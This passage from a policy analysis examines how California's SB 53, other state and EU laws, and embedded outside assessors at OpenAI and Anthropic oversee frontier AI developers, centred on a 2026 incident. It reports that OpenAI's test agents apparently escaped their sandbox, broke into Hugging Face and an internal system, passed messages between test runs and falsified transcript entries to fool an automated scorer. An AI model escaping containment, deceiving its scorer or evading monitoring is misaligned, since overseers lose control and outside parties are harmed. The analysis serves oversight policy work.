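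Two Assembly committees discussed this on 10 August at a joint hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether the portal had received any reports. According to a transcript from CalMatters, Snow didn't say yes or no, but answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI attack had not met the threshold. He had already acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures, and said his office had since briefed developers on their duties.

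Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders can't find out by requesting the reports, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year. That requirement doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, so a company could stop sending them without the public learning of it.

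### Whether the attack was an "incident"

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. In the table, "the attack" means the one on Hugging Face.

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No. There are no reports of injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. There are no reports of harm on that scale |
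| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan and Snow mostly discussed whether an incident had to hurt 50 people or cost $1 billion. Only the fourth kind of incident might have covered the attack, because it doesn't require actual harm.

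OpenAI's agents were taking a test, ExploitGym, at the time. SB 53 excludes deception only within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI wanted the agents to hack inside the test and had tried to keep them there, so the exclusion probably didn't apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

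The other conditions are harder to judge. Some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, which is plainly deceptive, but they seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer. Whether that scorer counts as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring" is a legal question. A court would also have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks, but breaking into one company falls far short of causing $1 billion in damage.

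Snow gave his answer at the hearing, several days before the outside investigators found the most relevant evidence, the falsified entries. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't explain how the office applied the fourth definition to this attack.

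Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the committees that one of the models involved in the company's break-ins was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but doesn't require them, so a developer might have to report one break-in but not another that did the same damage.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. This was a change from OpenAI's 2 June proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which called for reports of incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would have left out the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack.

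In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. Its author, Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, believes it would have covered the attack. Lawmakers were still questioning AI executives in October (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

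### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. It places an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, where some officials already examine the state's banks. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which Cal OES has no power to do, but a problem that begins just after one audit may go unexamined for a year.

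In Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), OpenAI welcomed the three laws as a common baseline for the country. The company also wants Congress to turn them into a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to access on demand. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model and appoint outside experts to help. It can ask for access to the model through an API, or for its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to back these powers with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

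The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also sets shorter deadlines for some incidents. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. The AI Office could probably have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a small share of the agents. The office's authority over a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release is much less certain.

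### When an official would have learned of the attack

The attack began on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible. Suppose OpenAI sent its internal-use summaries on the first day of each quarter, and every incident law in the table was in force and covered the attack.

| Route | Date | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access: the first relevant security alert | 27 June | 14 before |
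| Standing access: agents take over an internal system | 5 July | 6 before |
| OpenAI's public announcement | 21 July | 10 after |
| Incident report under New York's 72-hour rule | 23 July | 12 after |
| Incident report under the EU code's five-day rule | 25 July | 14 after |
| Incident report under SB 53 | 4 August | 24 after |
| Quarterly summary under SB 53 | 1 October | 82 after |

The dates in the last four rows are deadlines, and a company could report sooner. KQED reported, without giving a date, that OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the attack. Still, if OpenAI had said nothing publicly and used all the time SB 53 allows, California could have waited two weeks longer than it did. The announcement left even basic facts unclear, and by 24 July neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

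The quarterly summary does worst. It might not have mentioned the attack unless OpenAI had assessed the attack as a sign of catastrophic risk. A summary on 1 July would have come after two early warnings, the agents' messages in late May and the alert on 27 June. But OpenAI's incident leaders hadn't yet understood why the messages mattered, so they could hardly have summarised the danger for the state.

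The deadline for reporting an incident also depends on when the company recognises it as one. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as a reportable incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. If it had counted from 5 July, the deadline would have been 20 July, after the attack was over. A company with poor monitoring may miss an incident altogether and truthfully say that it had nothing to report.

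Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53, the only route that doesn't depend on the developer. Hugging Face could have told Cal OES on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't yet know whose agent it was. SB 53 also requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but not the public's.

The table measures only how early each route delivers information, and an official who saw the warnings in time might still have misjudged them.

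### The case for fixed reports

Fixed reports take little staff time to review. If eight developers each file four summaries a year and an official spends a week on each, the work takes 32 weeks, less than one person's working year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff supervising each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervising eight AI developers on that scale would take 120 to 160 people, and the state would have to compete with the developers to hire many of them.

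Standard reports also let officials compare companies, as bank call reports do. SB 53 doesn't allow much comparison yet, because each developer sets its own thresholds and may choose its own schedule. California could ask every developer for the share of agent activity it monitors in each internal system, the number of severe alerts, and the median time to detect a problem.

A less obvious advantage of fixed reports is that officials get the information even if they don't ask for it. JPMorgan's examiners could have demanded the list of trades behind the London losses but didn't until it was too late. If a form had required the bank to explain any new method that cut its reported risk by more than a fifth, the examiners would have received an explanation without asking.

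Limiting officials' discretion has value in itself. An official who can demand anything could burden a company because of a political dispute, or go easy on one that might offer a job. With a fixed list, the company knows what it must report, and a court can tell fairly easily whether it complied. The state also holds fewer secrets that could leak.

Cost matters most to companies that are still growing. A critic of stronger monitoring duties told Fortune (2026) that such duties could create a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI, because young developers would have to pay for teams, technology and review committees. SB 53 partly avoids this by reserving its heavier duties for large developers. Resident inspection would be harder to scale down, since even a small company would need staff to answer the inspector's questions.

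The broader argument for SB 53 is that nobody knows enough yet to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, warns that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later decisions. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government verifies what they say.

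SB 53 is weak on verification because it gives Cal OES no way to verify a summary. The Carnegie report accepts that California must build up its capacity to evaluate and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Private assessors as a substitute

Several proposals would have private organisations do the checking. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their frameworks. The most capable developers would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. The assessments would cover internal deployments, internal monitoring, model security and progress towards AI that improves itself. CAISI would receive the findings.

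The blueprint accepts that tests tied to a model's release may not show governments enough about how abilities develop. That is an important concession from a developer, and the proposed assessments would cover much of what SB 53's summaries leave out. CAISI would also test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend safeguards, not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

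Private assessment lets an outside assessor examine a developer closely while the government receives only a standard report. It can also draw on experts who don't want to work for the state. But an assessor that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, and certification helps only if CAISI is willing to withdraw it. Findings are also less useful than the records behind them. If an assessor wrote that monitoring was "generally effective", an official would need to ask which systems the assessor had tested and what the monitoring had missed.

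As first drafted, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have offered developers some protection from lawsuits if private bodies approved by the attorney general certified them. This would have given developers a stronger reason to cooperate, but it could also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient assessor.

### The case for discretion

A reporting form can cover only the dangers its drafters have thought of. California's legislators wrote in 2025 that incident reporting helps to monitor models' "post-deployment impacts". Less than a year later, the most serious public incident involved an unreleased model in a test. A form written in 2025 would probably not have included a question about whether agents in separate test runs could leave each other messages.

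Changing the reporting requirements also takes time. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature can still amend that definition, as OpenAI has asked, but an inspector could ask every developer a new question the next day.

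Before the state sees anything, the company also chooses which risks to assess, how to summarise them and whether an event meets the definition of an incident. Cal OES can't challenge how the company classified an event if it never learns of the event. Staff may in good faith not report a problem because they believe they have fixed it. Banks had similar freedom in classifying loans as bad, and unexpected inspections in Italy led them to report more bad loans.

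Companies can also prepare much more easily for regular questions than for ones they haven't been asked before. If officials ask every quarter for the share of agent activity that a company monitors, its managers may raise the figure by extending cheap monitoring to harmless activity.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that discretion is dangerous, since supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little accountability. It sets three conditions for using supervisors: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three.

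The Hugging Face attack supports the first condition fairly well, at least against SB 53 as it stands, because the fixed reports are not known to have revealed anything the public didn't already have. A better reporting law might have done more. The third condition is the most doubtful because it depends on whether a government can hire people who recognise a warning when they see one. Defenders of SB 53 could reasonably reply that giving an ignorant official broad powers is worse than giving them a standard form to review.

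### Reports that tell inspectors where to look

Fixed reports and access on demand work better together. One simple way to combine them is for the developer to keep a short index of events, with a much lower threshold for inclusion than SB 53 sets for reporting. Each time a model exceeded its permissions, the developer would record the date, the system involved, what the model reached and who decided the matter was closed. The inspector could then ask for the full file on any entry.

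If eight developers each logged 50 events a month and an official spent two minutes on each, reading them all would take about 13 hours a month. OpenAI's alert of 27 June might have looked routine in such a list. The entry for the agents' takeover of an internal system on 5 July should have stood out, provided it reached the official within a day or so rather than at the end of the month.

The law could also tie stronger powers to particular entries. If a model reached an outside company's systems or took control of an internal system, the inspector could see the logs and interview staff within a day. For anything else, the inspector would have to give a written reason. This would limit unfocused searches without requiring lawmakers to predict every question. The EU's sequence of documents first and evaluation second is similar, but it could be too slow for an attack that lasts a weekend.

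California already has part of what it needs to combine fixed reports with access on demand. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it gives no official a routine right to read them. Adding that right would require no new paperwork and would let inspectors see what each company thought too sensitive to publish.

If inspectors visited only companies whose reports looked bad, every company would have a stronger reason to make its reports look good. Some visits should therefore be random. Suppose a team can carry out four thorough reviews a quarter among eight developers, and chooses two from the reports and two by lot. The chance that the random draw misses a particular developer all year is

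(6/8)^4 ≈ 32%

so each developer has about a 68 per cent chance of at least one random review a year, however reassuring its reports are. The random reviews would also show how far to trust the reports. If inspectors kept finding serious events that were missing from the index, they would know that choosing visits by the index was a mistake.

Inspectors' questions could in turn improve the form. After July 2026, for example, an inspector would have wanted to ask every developer whether agents in separate test runs can communicate. If the answers proved useful, the state could add that question to the form. It could also drop questions that had never led anyone to look further.

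## Who holds the access and on what terms: the embedded assessors of late 2026

The closest anyone has come to standing access at a frontier developer is a private arrangement. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, and by early December it was publicly arguing with one of the assessors about how much their agreement covered.

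### Two promises in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and thought every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Embedded assessors were the first of his three steps, because without them nobody could check whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so.

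Amodei wanted a team from an organisation such as METR to have ongoing "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. He cited bank supervision as the precedent. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its competitors did, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of those competitors.

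Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

"Employee-like" access could mean many things, since a senior safety researcher can see far more than a new recruit in sales. Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI soon after the pledges, define it as access to whatever the company's own staff see when they carry out similar risk assessments, or whatever its senior alignment researchers see. They say the company should also provide anything else the assessor asks for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the assessor.

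In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed requiring them as one of five elements of a law on frontier AI, so that companies, including Anthropic, would no longer decide whether to have them. He said the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry.

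### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had worked with the company before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and on Transluce's account.

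| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
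| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A sample of that run's checkpoints and transcripts, and its monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This is valuable because OpenAI doesn't have to guess in advance what METR will find interesting. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

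Goodfire's role is harder to call independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but an inspector would probably classify Goodfire as a supplier.

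OpenAI presented the four agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from that stronger promise. He was also glad that OpenAI was running the programme, with credible partners, when nobody was forcing it to.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It wants to know whether models try to undermine the controls on them, or on their successors, which it calls subversion. It will examine four claims:

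1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo Research plans one public report on the first claim and another on the rest. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

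Each of the four claims is that something is absent or would be noticed, so how well Apollo can support them depends on how much it sees. A single clear transcript of a model disabling its monitor would refute the third claim, but supporting it would take broad coverage of internal use. Suppose a model's training has ten stages and one of them rewards subversion. An assessor who sees one stage, picked at random, has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the faulty one. If the assessor finds nothing, the fault could still be in any of the other nine.

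The December dispute was about how much access the assessment would include. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

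Chen's word "initial" matters because OpenAI had described the work as having two stages, and a company might reasonably begin with a small part of its training system and extend the access once the arrangements worked. But OpenAI's published list for the first stage included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour as well as training records. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess Apollo's claims.

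Apollo may still get more access, since the talks were continuing. It knew it was accepting a compromise; EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If the scope stays narrow, Apollo's right to describe those limits will matter a great deal, because readers could otherwise mistake a report that found no subversion in one part of one training run for a verdict on OpenAI's models in general.

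### The terms beside the promise

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states directly that Transluce's access is new for an outside evaluator but not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The next table compares the published terms of the Apollo and Transluce pilots with the design choices in the GovAI paper.

| Choice | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
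|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | A continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Agreed in advance |
| Parity with staff | From selected material to whatever comparable staff can see | The same access as comparable staff, with reasons for any refusal | Selected material. OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
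| Redaction | From a broad right to a narrow one | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but Apollo's terms don't allow this simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, and a published reply from the developer | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce |
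| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and later a government body | Transluce can go to executives and to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

Length affects what an assessor is likely to see happen. Suppose a developer has two serious incidents a year, at random times. The chance that at least one begins during an assessment lasting t years is

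1 − e^(−2t)

which is about 21 per cent for six weeks and 49 per cent for four months. The assessor can still read about earlier incidents, and Transluce will have a large number of old transcripts. But somebody who is already there can ask staff to keep a damaged system as it is before they repair it.

None of the published terms for Apollo and Transluce gives them a right to arrive unannounced, a weakness that the table's timing row doesn't show. An assessor who stays for months needs that right less, since a company would find it harder to hide its normal practices for months than for a day. The dates matter more for a six-week visit, because a developer could postpone an embarrassing training experiment until January.

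The redaction rules are broader than GovAI's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence even when a conclusion rests on it, but Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to judge it. Transluce has a similar right, and it will also list the access it requested and say what OpenAI approved or declined.

The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted, which gives OpenAI's overseers a source that management has not edited. OpenAI's directors seem to have lacked such a source in 2022. This arrangement doesn't help a government official, who would receive the same version as everyone else.

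The most important restriction for an inspector is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will be able to test at least one. If Transluce found that such a model shared the tendencies of the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but could not include the finding in its public report.

None of these terms requires OpenAI to act on a finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. The developer still wouldn't have to fix anything, but it couldn't drop a recommendation unnoticed.

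In its defence, OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's plans lend some support to OpenAI's expectation of deeper relationships, since the two intend to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't finalised the details.

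Starting small is defensible for a company that has just had a serious security failure, but it is not what Altman promised. OpenAI would have avoided much of the criticism if it had said so itself.

### Reading the company's messages, code and computing records

A wider version of embedded assessment would cover the whole company. Assessors would have standing permission to read staff messages, shared code and records of computing use, and would decide for themselves what to look into. The argument is that many of the most important risks come from how a company works, such as who may start a training run or what happens to an awkward test result. A list of approved models and documents can't cover a problem that nobody has noticed. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to expand this way eventually, so that assessors can find more "unknown unknowns". They list messaging channels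 among the ways to learn from staff.

Assessors with access to code might have found the error in Anthropic's reward code without testing the model, and computing records can reveal an unlisted training run. Messages can show how people reached a decision. When OpenAI's on-call team advised in June that a test run could continue, its messages probably showed how sure the team was, whereas a formal incident record might contain only the advice.

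Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, complained to NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where its staff message each other. She considers this a glaring omission for anyone supposed to have an employee's access. Without it, an assessor has to ask about each event separately, and can only ask about events they already know happened.

Full read access would also be the most intrusive term in any of these agreements, because staff discuss their health, pay and colleagues on the same systems they use for work. As with near-miss records, staff might write less if they knew an assessor could read it. If 5,000 employees each send 50 messages a day, the assessor gets 250,000 new messages daily, which is too many to read, and can only search them.

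Limiting access to the channels for training, safety testing and incident response would exclude most of the private material. A log of every search would deter snooping, but managers who read it would learn what the assessors suspected. Somebody outside both organisations could hold the log instead and open it only after a complaint. Assessors would make fewer unexpected discoveries under these limits, but that seems worth accepting so that people still write what they think in the channels.

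### What staff can tell an assessor

Interviews can partly substitute for reading messages, but OpenAI has restricted interviews too. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

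Suppose 200 people work on a training run and five of them know about a serious fault. If the company approves 20 of the 200 at random, the chance that the list includes at least one of the five is

1 − C(195, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 41%

A company that approved its most knowledgeable people would do better than this, and one that approved its most discreet people would do worse.

The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

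The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and it pushes Apollo to look for better evidence than one person's memory. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell the company what it heard, so if only three people knew about the monitor, managers could guess who had talked.

This would worry staff anywhere, but especially at OpenAI, which had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, only weeks earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

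On 8 October the researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, denying they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals followed an investigation, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

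The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled anything at all. OpenAI's position is reasonable in principle, because a company can't let each employee decide which outsiders may have its secrets, however well the employee means. Whoever is right, staff who have just watched three colleagues lose their jobs over alleged disclosures to a safety organisation will hesitate before answering an assessor's unplanned question. The researchers have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it would be surprising if the dismissals had no such effect.

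An approved list has one real advantage, which is that it tells the people on it that they may speak. Everyone else probably takes it to mean that they may not. A better rule would let any employee talk to an embedded assessor about safety without telling a manager, and would forbid the company to punish them for it. The assessor would already be bound to keep the company's secrets, so the only information to leave the company would be what the assessor already had or would soon receive.

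A government inspector might offer staff more protection than a private assessor can. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover telling Apollo about a danger, but they might cover telling a federal inspector. If the inspector could question people under oath, as bank examiners can, a nervous employee could also tell a manager that they had been required to answer.

### Private assessors or officials

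The first argument for private assessors is their expertise. METR and Apollo have spent years testing frontier models, and they can hire faster than a federal agency can. Faisal reports that OpenAI makes a related argument against government-led oversight, which is that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models.

Private assessors also know the people they have to question. They share the researchers' vocabulary and can tell when an alarming message is a joke. If an intelligence official joined a safety team's chat channel, the team might stop posting there.

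Another argument for a private group is that it could work for whichever part of the US government ends up running AI policy. Several want that role, and expertise built up in one department could go to waste if another wins. A private group would also be less intrusive, because officials would get answers to particular questions without sitting inside some of the country's most important companies. Americans who object to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in private firms have reason to value that distance.

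These arguments are strongest in the short run. A government that always relies on private assessors won't develop expertise of its own and will have trouble telling a good assessor from a bad one. The argument about intrusion also depends on what the assessor may pass on. If officials can ask for anything the assessor sees, the company has little more privacy than it would with an inspector.

The main reply is that a company can narrow or withdraw access that it gives voluntarily. Apollo's dispute shows how this can happen without anyone breaking a contract, since a disagreement over what "selected" material meant was enough. Apollo could complain, wait or leave, whereas a bank that refused its examiners on similar grounds would face penalties.

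Officials have a different weakness because they answer to politicians. The federal testing office, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic in June. The administration could use an inspector's finding about Anthropic in its legal fight with the company, and withhold a similar finding about a company it favours. Private assessors would also have to worry about keeping the White House happy if companies let them in only because it asked.

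Congress could reduce the danger by giving inspectors fixed terms and requiring them to send serious findings to its committees as well as to the department. It could also make them record any instruction from a political appointee to change a finding. These measures would leave evidence of interference, though they would not stop a determined president.

### Capture by familiarity

Both private assessors and officials can become too sympathetic to the company they watch. Money is the most obvious cause, and the OpenAI pilots partly address it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, and a candidate who had criticised the company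 might wonder how broadly it would interpret those grounds.

The hope of being invited back is another cause, as METR has acknowledged about itself. A legal right of access would largely remove that pressure but would do less about friendship or shared assumptions. After a year in the same building, an assessor may come to see a missing safeguard the way the staff do, as something everyone knows about and plans to fix.

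Apollo doesn't look captured so far. It had done joint research with OpenAI, including the studies of o3's checkpoints, and still criticised the company publicly less than three weeks after announcing the pilot. Chen's reply shows the downside of doing that, and a smaller organisation with fewer other partners might have kept quiet.

Rotation is the usual remedy. If a team of six replaces one member every two months, each person stays for a year and there are always five who know the company's systems. But few people in AI can do this work, so the newcomer may well be a former colleague of the people being assessed. Having a second organisation repeat part of the work would catch some of what rotation misses. If both teams read the same 100 transcripts and the resident team finds three problems while the second team finds ten, someone should investigate the difference.

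A law could combine the two kinds of access. It would give the government the right to enter, and an agency would choose private assessors from a list and send them in. The company could veto people or questions only on security grounds, which it would have to explain. The assessors would do most of the technical work and give the agency their full findings, including those about internal models. The law would also need to protect staff who talked to the assessors, since a private assessor can't offer legal protection on its own.

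The agency would still need technical staff, perhaps a dozen at first, to repeat some of the tests and read the transcripts behind the most reassuring conclusions. They could also inspect the company after a serious incident, when its regular assessors might have to explain why they hadn't anticipated it.
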